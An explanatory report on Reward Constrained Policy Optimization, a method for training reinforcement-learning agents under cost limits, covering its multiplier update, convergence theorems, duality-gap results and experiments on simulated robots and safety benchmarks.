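# Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) and deep reinforcement learning under constraints

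## What problem was RCPO meant to solve?

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a measured cost at or below a stated limit. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proposed it in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* to replace penalties whose weights a designer picks by hand. Chen Tessler and Shie Mannor worked at the Technion in Haifa, and Daniel Mankowitz worked at DeepMind in London. They presented the paper as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019.

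In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s (for a robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action a (the torque at each motor) and receives a number r, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, π; in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. One run from a starting state to an end, such as a fall or a time limit, is an episode. Its score is the return, a sum in which a discount factor γ slightly below 1 shrinks the later rewards:

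r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

J_R(π) is the average of this sum over many episodes under a policy π. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes J_R.

Judging an action by the return of the whole episode is slow and noisy, because hundreds of later actions and a good deal of luck also go into that number. Many methods therefore train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return still to come from a given state, V(s), and it can learn after every single step thanks to the Bellman equation:

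V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The value of a state s equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state s′ that follows. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the critic's estimate for s moves after one step towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for s′. The actor's parameters then change to favour actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

### Weights chosen by hand

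A computer game comes with a score, but someone has to write the reward for a walking robot. Tessler and colleagues give the example of Humanoid, a figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo that has to walk forward as far as it can in a fixed time without falling. The reward increases with forward speed. To guide learning, the task's designers added a bonus for staying alive and penalties for energy use and for the force with which the feet strike the floor, each with its own coefficient.

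The task doesn't determine those coefficients. Speed, energy and impact come in different units, so each coefficient sets an exchange rate that has no natural value. Each set of coefficients has its own optimal policy. The designer trains the agent, looks at the result, changes a coefficient and trains again, and each round requires a full training run.

A hypothetical robot with two gaits shows why this search can be frustrating. Running earns 10 per episode and causes 4 units of wear, while walking earns 6 and causes none. Running scores higher if the weight on wear is below 1, and walking scores higher if it is above 1. If the designer can accept an average wear of 2, a policy that runs in half of its episodes would meet that target and earn an average of 8, but no weight reliably produces that level of wear.

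In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe region smaller than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained policies pursued reward and massively violated the safety constraint. With a weight of 5, they kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

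A penalty weight that works on one robot also doesn't carry over to the next. Tessler and colleagues found that tasks with high returns needed heavier penalties, and that the same penalties could ruin behaviour in tasks with low returns. A fixed weight can also be wrong within a single training run, because returns grow as the agent improves. A penalty heavy enough for the end of training may outweigh the reward at the beginning, and the agent may settle early on doing nothing to avoid the penalty.

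Tessler and colleagues call this practice "reward shaping". The term has an older, narrower sense, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999 and covers only additions to the reward whose special form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A hand-weighted penalty is meant to change the optimal policy, and this report uses "reward shaping" to mean adding such a penalty.

### A limit, and a price for exceeding it

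The alternative is to state the limit itself. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the usual model of states, actions and rewards with a second signal added, a cost c(s, a) at each step. Writing J_C(π) for the cost of an episode, combined in some stated way and averaged over episodes, the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ α

A policy is feasible if it respects the limit α, however little reward it earns. The designer sets α in the units of the cost, such as a share of the motors' maximum torque, and can check whether the trained policy respects it. This is an improvement over choosing a weight, which has no meaning that anyone could check. The designer still has to pick the right cost and a sensible limit.

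To find such a policy, most methods turn the constrained problem back into an unconstrained one with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − α)

The multiplier works as a price. Each unit of cost above the limit takes λ off the objective, and each unit of slack below it adds λ. For any fixed λ the term λα is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r − λc, which is exactly the hand-weighted penalty again. The difference is that λ now moves during training:

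λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − α))

where η is a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit the price rises; while there is slack it falls. For the robot with two gaits and a limit of 2, a price below 1 makes running the better choice, wear stands at 4 and the price climbs. Above 1 the robot walks, wear drops to 0 and the price comes down again. The update finds the break-even price of 1 without anyone having to guess it, though in this crude case the robot may keep switching gaits around it. The scheme remains current: *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes training on r − λc, with λ updated in parallel, as a common way of solving CMDPs.

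### Which costs a critic can learn

"Combined in some stated way" hides a choice that matters a great deal for RCPO. The costs of an episode can be added up with discounting, in the same way as rewards. Achiam and colleagues did this when they charged their agents a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. They can also be averaged per step, as in a limit on a robot's mean torque:

E[(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}) / T] ≤ α

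with T the length of the episode. Or the constraint can concern the probability of an event, for instance that a rover crossing a rocky grid crashes in at most a given share of its runs.

Limiting the expected cumulative cost is different from limiting the probability of failure, even when both use the same cost signal. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1. One policy takes 50 unsafe steps in 1% of episodes and none in the rest, while another takes a single unsafe step in 50% of episodes. Both have an expected total cost of 0.5, but the second is 50 times as likely to enter danger in a given episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formulations and notes that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two are not equivalent.

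A critic can learn the discounted sum with the usual Bellman equation, using the cost c in place of the reward r. The discounted cost from a state is the cost of the next step plus γ times the discounted cost from the state that follows.

The per-step average does not split up in this way. A torque cost of 0.3 on one step adds 0.3/1000 to the average of an episode that lasts 1,000 steps, and 0.3/50 to that of an episode that ends in a fall after 50. The contribution depends on the episode's length, which is unknown until the episode ends and is not available to a critic that receives only the current state. The difficulty would be smaller if every episode had the same length, because the average would be a sum divided by a constant, and a critic that also received the time remaining could estimate it.

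The probability of failure is similarly hard to constrain because it depends on the whole trajectory. If the first crash ends the episode and costs 1, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a crash. But an ordinary critic discounts future costs. With γ = 0.99, the value Tessler and colleagues used, a crash at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a crash at the start, so the critic's estimate understates late failures. This mismatch between discounted critics and undiscounted limits still causes difficulty; *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) has to convert an episode's cost budget into the critic's units before comparing the two.

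The critic is not essential. Mestres and colleagues show that the likelihood-ratio gradient, a classical estimator, works for any bounded function of a trajectory, including averages and failure probabilities. It multiplies the outcome of the whole episode by the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. This reintroduces the noise that critics are meant to reduce and rules out algorithms that update from a few steps at a time. Tessler and colleagues name this as one of the two main defects of the plain Lagrangian method. The other is that many constraints are not convex, so the method may not converge to a feasible policy.

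### What was old and what was new

The theory of CMDPs was well developed before RCPO, and Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph is the standard reference. Linear programming finds the optimal policy when the problem is finite and its dynamics are known. A robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics meets neither condition, so researchers turned to learning methods.

Learned multipliers also predate RCPO. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analysed an actor-critic algorithm that learns one. According to *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023), this was the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs, and it stored its values in a lookup table. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation…*, replaced the table with a parametrised approximation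 for CMDPs with discounted costs. In all of this work, as in RCPO, the critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

By 2017, Achiam and colleagues had also applied the multiplier update given above to neural network policies, as a baseline for their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They objected that a slowly learned multiplier can be expected to produce a feasible policy only at the end of training. CPO recomputes its multipliers from scratch at every update, using a local approximation of the problem, and takes only small steps, so each intermediate policy should stay close to feasible. Its guarantees apply to discounted sums of cost.

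In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set a stricter goal of no violations in any state at any point in training. They add a "safety layer" after the policy network. A small model predicts how the next action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, and the layer replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that the model predicts to be safe. The model must be fitted before training begins, and Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to do this.

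In their first table, Tessler and colleagues compare RCPO with the safety layer, CPO, hand-weighted penalties and the policy-gradient algorithm PPO without constraints. They compare the methods by whether they handle discounted sums, handle per-step averages, work without prior knowledge and are "reward agnostic", meaning unaffected by the scale of the reward. They list RCPO as the only method that meets all four criteria. By their account, CPO does not handle averages, the safety layer needs prior knowledge, and hand-weighted penalties are sensitive to reward scale. The paper's three claims of novelty correspond to these criteria, and they are not equally credible.

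RCPO handles more general constraints than CPO, but its claim to generality is weaker when compared with older algorithms. Borkar's 2005 algorithm already dealt with average costs, as did a 2012 algorithm by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan that also used function approximation. Tessler and colleagues cite both. These algorithms limit the long-run average cost of a process that never ends. This average has its own Bellman equation, in which the critic learns how much better or worse than average each state is. RCPO adds support for episodes that end, failure probabilities, and deep networks with an ordinary discounted critic.

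The multiplier adapts to the scale of the reward without manual tuning, but it takes longer when the reward is larger. If the reward of the two-gait robot grows tenfold, the multiplier's break-even value rises from 1 to 10. With the same step size, the multiplier needs roughly ten times as long to reach it, and the robot keeps breaking the limit in the meantime. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) evidently did not consider the matter settled, since *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* introduces a separate technique to make multiplier methods insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

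The comparison with the safety layer on prior knowledge is fair but incomplete. Dalal and colleagues themselves describe their pre-trained model as a basic form of prior knowledge, but its purpose is to prevent constraint violations during learning. An agent that starts from nothing has to violate a constraint many times before it can learn to avoid doing so. RCPO gets its tick in this column by accepting those violations, which none of the four columns records.

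The new element in RCPO is therefore narrower than the table suggests, and lies in how it trains the critic. Earlier methods either limited a cost that a critic could learn directly or dropped the critic and learned from whole episodes. RCPO trains the critic on a substitute, the discounted sum of per-step costs, and uses it to guide the policy, but still updates the multiplier according to the designer's original constraint.

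## How does RCPO work, and what does its proof guarantee?

Apart from this use of two cost measures, RCPO is an ordinary actor-critic method.

### One iteration

The agent first runs its current policy for a number of steps. For each step it records the state s, the action a, the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′. It then replaces every reward with a penalised reward:

r̂ = r − λc

Adding the penalty takes very little code. *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR Blogposts article that explains RCPO and includes a replication, adds it to an existing PPO implementation by subtracting one term where the program computes returns.

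The critic learns next, and with the largest step size, η₃. Its estimate V(s) moves towards the target

r − λc + γV(s′)

so it comes to predict the discounted reward still to come minus λ times the discounted cost still to come. Tessler and colleagues call this discounted cost the guiding penalty. Algorithm 1 in their paper has a misprint in the target, with the current state s where the next state s′ should be. A critic trained that way would value each state as if the agent stayed in it forever, and would learn nothing about what follows. The full version in the paper's appendix is correct.

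RCPO then updates the actor as usual, using a smaller step size, η₂, and the penalised return instead of the ordinary one.

RCPO updates the multiplier λ last, with the smallest step size, η₁, and only after an episode ends. It computes the original constraint's value over the whole episode, such as the mean torque, or 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The average of this value over episodes is J_C. RCPO then adds η₁(J_C − α) to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

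The two updates use different measures because they require different information. The actor's update depends on which actions raise the cost, and a critic can estimate this with far less noise than whole-episode outcomes. The multiplier's update depends only on the distance from the limit, which the program can read off a finished episode. If the multiplier relied on the critic's discounted cost instead, training would enforce a limit on that quantity rather than the one the designer specified.

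The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, a hypothetical robot might have a limit of 0.25 on mean torque, with γ = 0.99. Under one policy, it walks for 1,000 steps at a torque of 0.2, which meets the limit and gives a discounted cost of about 20. Under another, it uses a torque of 0.3 and falls after 50 steps. This breaks the limit, but the discounted cost is about 12 because the episode ends early. The guiding penalty is therefore smaller for the policy that falls. A rising multiplier would widen the gap, and only the reward for walking would offset it.

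### A worked example

A problem with one state and one step per episode shows how the policy and the multiplier interact. An agent picks a torque a between 0 and 1, earns a reward of 2a − a² and incurs a cost of a, which must not exceed 0.25. Because there is only one step, the guiding penalty and the true cost are the same. The best torque is 1 without the limit, for a reward of 1, and 0.25 with it, for a reward of 0.4375.

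For a fixed λ the agent maximises 2a − a² − λa. The derivative, 2 − 2a − λ, is zero at a = 1 − λ/2, so a torque of 0.25 requires λ = 1.5. Suppose that the agent finds the best torque exactly after each change of λ, and that η₁ = 0.5:

| Updates of λ so far | Multiplier | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 1.416 | 0.292 |
| 20 | 1.495 | 0.252 |

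Each update removes a quarter of the remaining excess, so the torque converges to the limit but exceeds it in every round. A step size of 2 would reach the right multiplier in one update, but choosing it requires knowing how strongly the torque responds to λ, and a learning agent doesn't have that information in advance.

Solving the whole problem anew for each λ is too expensive in deep reinforcement learning, so the policy and the multiplier both move a little at a time:

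a ← a + η₂(2 − 2a − λ)

λ ← λ + η₁(a − 0.25)

Near the solution, the distances of a and λ from their final values change according to a two-by-two matrix with eigenvalues 1 − η₂ ± √(η₂(η₂ − η₁)). If η₁ is larger than η₂, the number under the root is negative, so the eigenvalues are complex and a and λ oscillate around the solution. If η₁ is smaller than η₂ and both step sizes are small, they approach the solution without oscillating.

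The break-even ratio of 1 is specific to this example. In *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, Baelde (2026) derives the general condition for a simplified problem with one policy parameter. Oscillation occurs when η₁/η₂ exceeds A²/(4g²), where A is the curvature of the penalised objective and g is the rate at which the cost changes with the parameter. Here A = 2 and g = 1, so the threshold is 1.

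Step sizes have large effects even in this small problem. Suppose the torque starts at 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and η₂ = 0.001. With η₁ = 0.1, the multiplier climbs to almost 8, more than five times its correct value, before the torque first falls to the limit. The torque then drops to zero and stays there for about 200 steps while the multiplier falls. With η₁ = 0.0001, neither the torque nor the multiplier oscillates, but the excess torque halves only about every 13,500 steps.

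RCPO's theory relies on the slow setting, where η₁ is much smaller than η₂. The policy then has time to converge to its best response to the current λ before λ changes noticeably. The analysis can therefore treat λ as constant while the policy learns, and treat the policy as fully trained whenever λ changes, as in the table. This separation of step sizes, called timescale separation, also gives the critic time to adjust to the policy, because the critic has the largest step size.

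In practice, implementations often use a larger step size for the multiplier than for the policy, which the convergence proof doesn't cover. Baelde lists the default settings of three reference implementations of PPO with a learned multiplier, and in all of them the multiplier's step size is more than 100 times the policy's, to avoid long periods of constraint violation. ICLR Blogposts also used a larger step for the multiplier, and acknowledges that this breaks an assumption of the RCPO paper. Whether a given ratio causes oscillation depends on the task. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sensitivity to the relative step sizes and oscillation near the constraint limit as common problems of such multiplier updates.

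When the multiplier λ changes quickly, the estimates from RCPO's single critic also become outdated, because they incorporate the old value of λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore train separate critics for reward and cost and combine their estimates using the current λ.

### The multiplier as a controller

If λ starts at zero and is never clipped, it equals η₁ times the sum of all past violations, with slack counted as negative. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues applied control theory to the multiplier.

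Integral control can hold the cost exactly at the limit. In the torque example, λ must stay at 1.5 at the solution even though the violation there is zero. This is possible only because the sum retains the effect of earlier violations. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with penalty methods, which it classifies as proportional control. If the weight on the cost were 10 times the current violation, the torque would settle at 0.375, still above the limit, because the weight would be zero at the limit.

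Because λ rises only when the constraint is violated, violations during training are unavoidable if λ starts too low. For λ to rise from zero to 1.5, the violations must add up to 1.5/η₁, which is 3 units of torque in the table. A larger η₁ reduces this total but makes oscillation more likely.

The sum also reacts late. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling fast, so λ peaks just as the violation ends. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag, a quarter of a cycle, when training a simulated four-legged robot. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that a parameter and its multiplier behave like a damped oscillator. Stooke and colleagues build on this by adding a proportional term, which increases the damping, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

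RCPO, like the standard libraries, uses different cost measures to update the policy and the multiplier. Baelde identifies this as a further source of oscillation when the environment changes in cycles, as in automated bidding for online advertisements, where traffic rises and falls over the day. The measured cost reflects these changes at once, but a critic trained on recent data lags behind. In Baelde's simplified model, the oscillation grows if the multiplier changes quickly and the mismatch between the two measures is large enough and at the right frequency. Using one estimate for both updates removes this source of oscillation, but any bias in the critic then shifts the limit that training enforces. RCPO's design therefore makes most sense in the setting its authors analysed, with a stable environment and a slow multiplier.

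### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 in the RCPO paper states that the plain Lagrangian method, without a critic, converges with probability 1 to a fixed point of the policy parameters and the multiplier. Its main assumption is that the step sizes for both shrink during training. Each sequence of step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, while the squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The multiplier's step size η₁ must also shrink faster than the policy's step size η₂, so that η₁/η₂ goes to zero. For example, step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k meet these conditions. Constant step sizes don't, and neither does the geometric decay that Tessler and colleagues used for the multiplier in their robot experiments. The theorem also assumes that the noise is bounded and that the parameters stay within bounds.

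A fixed point need not respect the limit, but by Lemma 1 it does if returns are bounded and every local minimum of the cost J_C is feasible. As long as the policy exceeds the limit, λ keeps growing, until the penalty outweighs the reward and the policy in effect minimises only cost. The policy can then converge only to a local minimum of the cost, which is feasible by assumption. This argument requires that λ have no upper bound.

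Theorem 2 covers RCPO itself. Because the actor now follows the guiding penalty, a very large λ drives it to a local minimum of the discounted cost. The theorem therefore assumes that every such minimum satisfies the original constraint. Under this assumption, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a robot whose average torque is limited. A policy that applies no torque has the lowest possible cost by either measure and is feasible. If gradient descent on the cost can reach such a policy from any starting parameters, the guarantee holds. The assumption is plausible for wear and energy use, where doing nothing is safe, but less so for a drone that must not hit the ground, since switching off the motors makes it fall.

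The paper's appendix describes what happens when the assumptions fail. If J_C has infeasible local minima, the algorithm may converge to a policy that breaks the limit. The constraint then acts only as a regulariser, penalising the policy with a weight no greater than the maximum λ the designer allows. If the guiding penalty has infeasible local minima, following its gradient may not lead to a policy that meets the constraint. Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the gradient of the true constraint from whole episodes instead, which gives up the advantages of a critic.

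Even when all the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees only that RCPO reaches a feasible policy in the limit of endless training. It gives no convergence rate, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop, and it doesn't limit the number of violations during training. It also doesn't guarantee how much reward the final policy earns. The guiding penalty can even prevent that policy from being locally optimal. At RCPO's fixed point, the gradient of the reward balances the gradient of the discounted cost, not the true cost, so a nearby policy may earn more reward at the same true cost.

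### Zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) addresses the remaining question of reward. For a fixed λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian J_R − λ(J_C − α) over all policies. d(λ) is never below P*, the highest reward of any feasible policy, because a feasible policy has J_C ≤ α, so the penalty term doesn't lower its value. The minimum of d(λ) over all λ is therefore the tightest upper bound on P* that the method can provide, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and P*. In the torque example, d(λ) = 1 − 0.75λ + λ²/4, which has a minimum of 0.4375 at λ = 1.5. This equals the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero.

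Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, even though it is not convex in the policy and non-convex problems can have a positive gap. They describe each policy by the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state-action pair. Reward and discounted cost are linear in these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, some policy has exactly those shares.

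The robot with two gaits shows why mixtures matter. Running earns it 10 with 4 units of wear, and walking earns it 6 with none. With a wear limit of 2, d(λ) is the larger of 10 − 2λ and 6 + 2λ, and its minimum is 8, at λ = 1. The robot also earns 8 if it runs in half of its episodes and walks in the rest. If it had to use one gait in every episode, the best feasible reward would be 6 and the gap would be 2.

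The theorem has four main conditions:

- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The policy can be any probability distribution over actions.
- The constraint concerns a discounted sum of costs.

The last condition excludes RCPO's limit on mean torque when episodes vary in length. The theorem also assumes a known limit in a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the duality gap is positive unless that range contains just one value.

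Paternain and colleagues prove an approximate version for neural networks. If the network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. They concede that common policy networks are less flexible, since they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. RCPO's robot policies were of this kind. They used a single bell curve for each motor, which can't divide its probability between two separate torques.

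The result makes a learned multiplier reasonable in principle, because some value of λ gives the right optimum, but it doesn't make that value easy to find. Minimising d(λ) is a convex problem with one variable per constraint, but each evaluation of d(λ) requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. Paternain and colleagues' convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for every λ. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge. The gap vanished when a shortest-path algorithm solved each round exactly, and shrank more slowly when the agent took one policy-gradient step per round, which is closer to what RCPO does.

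There is also no simple formula relating λ to the resulting cost. With exact optimisation, raising λ can never increase the cost, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it strictly lowers the cost if the objectives are strongly convex in the policy's parameters. Deep reinforcement learning meets neither condition. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ on each of eight tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. They add that updating λ automatically does not guarantee meeting the cost limit in practice.

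Even the correct λ may not identify the right policy. At λ = 1, the two-gait robot scores the same whether it runs, walks or mixes the two in any proportion, but most of these choices are wrong. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places but otherwise prefers a third place, and at the optimal multipliers all policies score the same. During training, their agent met both requirements on average over time, but it did so by switching between policies that each broke one, so stopping at an arbitrary moment would have produced a bad policy. They therefore feed λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating λ after training, so that it records which requirement has fallen behind.

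Such ties are a problem for the proof of RCPO's Theorem 1, which assigns each λ a single policy that the actor converges to and treats the multiplier as following a smooth path. For the two-gait robot, the best policy jumps from running to walking at λ = 1, and the paper's stated assumptions don't exclude such a jump.

Theorists are still working on guarantees for the policy that training ends with. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for methods that update policy and multiplier together apply to a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, any one of which may violate the limit badly. To guarantee the final policy, they add a bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy for each λ unique, and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient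 evaluations to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. The result covers policies stored in tables or built on linear features, but not deep networks like those RCPO trains.

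## How well does RCPO keep to its limits, and how does it compare with other methods?

The convergence proof applies to training that never ends, so only experiments can show how close RCPO comes to a limit in a finite run. Tessler and colleagues tested it on a small grid world and on six simulated robots, comparing it with a different method in each setting.

### A rover on a grid

In the grid world, a Mars rover starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right. Each step lowers the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. Since 5% of moves go in a random direction, the shorter routes, which pass more rocks, are riskier. The constraint limits the probability of a crash to 1% in one experiment and 50% in another. The experiments compare RCPO with the plain Lagrangian method, which learns from the outcomes of whole episodes.

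Tessler and colleagues found that RCPO converged faster and its results varied less at both limits. This is the paper's only direct test of the guiding penalty, and the task is an easy one for it because a crash ends the episode, so the guiding penalty and the true cost differ only by discounting. The multiplier started at 0.6 instead of zero to shorten training, and some early episodes began on random squares to help the rover explore. Each evaluation covered 1,024 episodes, so a crash rate of 1% means about 10 crashes, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points in the measured rate.

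### Six robots with a torque limit

The robot experiments limit mean torque to 25% of the maximum to make the motors last longer. Tessler and colleagues trained each robot for a million steps with PPO, starting the multiplier at zero. They compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. They left out CPO and the safety layer because neither was designed for a limit on an average, so these experiments include no other method for constrained problems.

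The table gives the reported reward and mean torque at the end of training. The last column shows the highest reward from any fixed weight that met the limit.

| Robot | PPO without penalty | RCPO | Best fixed weight within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 at 30.4% | 72.7 at 24.0% | 11.7 (weight 100) |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 at 24.6% | 591.6 at 25.2% | 3,364.1 (weight 0) |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 at 31.5% | 1,138.5 at 26.0% | 865.9 (weight 0.1) |
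| Humanoid | 617.1 at 28.6% | 606.1 at 24.3% | none |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 at 37.8% | 1,547.1 at 26.7% | −0.4 (weight 0.1) |
| Ant | 1,313.1 at 36.7% | 1,031.5 at 15.2% | 1,012.2 (weight 0.1) |

RCPO ends above the limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, by at most 1.7 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues call such policies "near feasible", but in the caption to their learning curves they accept only results at or below the limit, which excludes these three. Of the three tasks where RCPO met the limit, Swimmer is a clear success. On Humanoid, RCPO found the only policy within the limit and gave up just 2% of the reward. On Ant, it beat the best fixed weight by 2%.

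RCPO did worst on Walker2d, where PPO met the limit without any penalty and got more than five times as much reward. If RCPO's multiplier starts at zero, it stays there as long as the policy respects the limit, and RCPO is then the same as PPO. The most likely explanation for the gap is that torque exceeded the limit earlier in training, the multiplier rose, and the policy never recovered. Tessler and colleagues name Walker2d as an exception to RCPO's better performance but don't explain why.

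The result on Ant also suggests that training stopped too early. RCPO finished almost 10 points below the limit, so the multiplier should still have been falling. With more training, the robot could have used more torque and probably earned more reward.

The paper's results table gives no measure of spread, but its figures suggest a lot of noise. A heavier penalty weight should not raise torque, yet on Swimmer torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4% when the weight went from 0 to 0.00001, and on Humanoid a weight of 100 produced more torque than no penalty. A seven-point swing is much larger than the amount by which RCPO exceeded the limit on any robot, or the 0.7 points by which it stayed under the limit on Humanoid. Repeated runs could easily change which robots meet the limit.

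The fixed weights were also far apart. On HalfCheetah, a weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, while a weight 10,000 times larger, 0.1, cut it to 13.9% and stopped the robot from making progress. Any useful weight lies between these two, and a designer tuning by hand would have tried 0.001 next. The experiment shows that RCPO can find a workable penalty where a few coarse guesses fail, but not that it beats a carefully tuned weight.

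### Step sizes in theory and in the replication

The theory requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, but the paper's appendix gives the critic half the actor's learning rate in both experiments (0.0005 against 0.001 for the rover, and 0.00015 against 0.0003 for the robots). Learning rates are only a rough guide to speed, because the size of each update also depends on the gradient, but these settings don't follow the algorithm as stated. The multiplier does have the smallest rate, as the theory requires. For the robots, this rate started at 0.0000005 and decayed "to avoid oscillations", but so slowly that a million updates would reduce it by only 0.1%.

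The 2023 ICLR Blogposts replication covers only HalfCheetah. The replicators gave the actor and the critic the same learning rate, and they made the multiplier learn faster than the policy because penalties had much less effect than in the original. In their runs, a fixed penalty weight of 1.0 still gave a reward of about 1,500 at 39% torque, whereas Tessler and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 stopped the robot. RCPO still produced a robot that walked within the limit, and the replicators judged their results comparable to the original results.

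They suggest that PPO's clipping, which limits how far the policy can change in one update, may have weakened the penalty. But Tessler and colleagues also used PPO, so a difference in scaling seems more likely. If cost is a share of maximum torque, a weight of 0.1 takes at most 0.1 off the reward per step, while the unpenalised HalfCheetah earned about 3 per step in the original experiment. A penalty that small shouldn't stop the robot unless the program rescales the reward or measures torque in larger units, and neither is in the paper's list of settings.

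The replication's printed code may also contain an error. A comment correctly gives the multiplier's update as proportional to C − α, but the line below it subtracts a variable called `constraint_lambda` from C. If that variable holds a multiplier, the update doesn't use the limit. It may just be a misleading name for the limit. The replication is weak confirmation because it covers only one robot and its update rule is uncertain.

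### RCPO as a baseline

Later researchers mostly compare methods on shared benchmarks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced an early one, Safety Gym, in 2019. Spoor and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively on it. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, includes velocity tasks, where a robot should run fast without exceeding a speed limit, and navigation tasks, where it must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

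*On-Policy Algorithms*, from the open-source safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, reports results on 14 of these tasks after ten million training steps. The total cost of an episode must average at most 25. RCPO's mean cost meets this limit on all six velocity tasks but on only two of the eight navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a learned multiplier, meets it on five velocity tasks and three navigation tasks. CPO meets it on all six velocity tasks but on none of the navigation tasks.

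The table shows five of the tasks, with reward first and cost second in each cell.

| Task | RCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 3,140 ± 110; 12.3 ± 3.1 | 3,262 ± 80; 12.1 ± 6.6 | 3,099 ± 79; 14.1 ± 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 2,441 ± 452; 9.0 ± 9.3 | 2,946 ± 306; 3.4 ± 4.8 | 2,786 ± 173; 4.7 ± 6.7 |
| CarGoal1, navigation | 18.7 ± 2.7; 23.1 ± 12.6 | 13.3 ± 9.3; 21.7 ± 32.1 | 25.5 ± 2.7; 43.3 ± 14.4 |
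| PointGoal1, navigation | 15.3 ± 4.1; 30.6 ± 19.2 | 13.0 ± 7.0; 25.8 ± 35.0 | 20.5 ± 1.4; 28.8 ± 7.8 |
| CarButton1, navigation | −2.0 ± 3.0; 43.5 ± 31.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0; 55.5 ± 89.6 | 0.8 ± 1.6; 37.9 ± 27.4 |

On the Ant velocity task, the three methods are nearly equal. On navigation tasks, costs vary so widely that an average within the limit doesn't reliably indicate whether any single run stayed within it. CPO earns a high reward on CarGoal1, but its cost is far above the limit, so this result doesn't show that it is better than RCPO. On CarButton1, all three methods exceed the limit and earn almost no reward.

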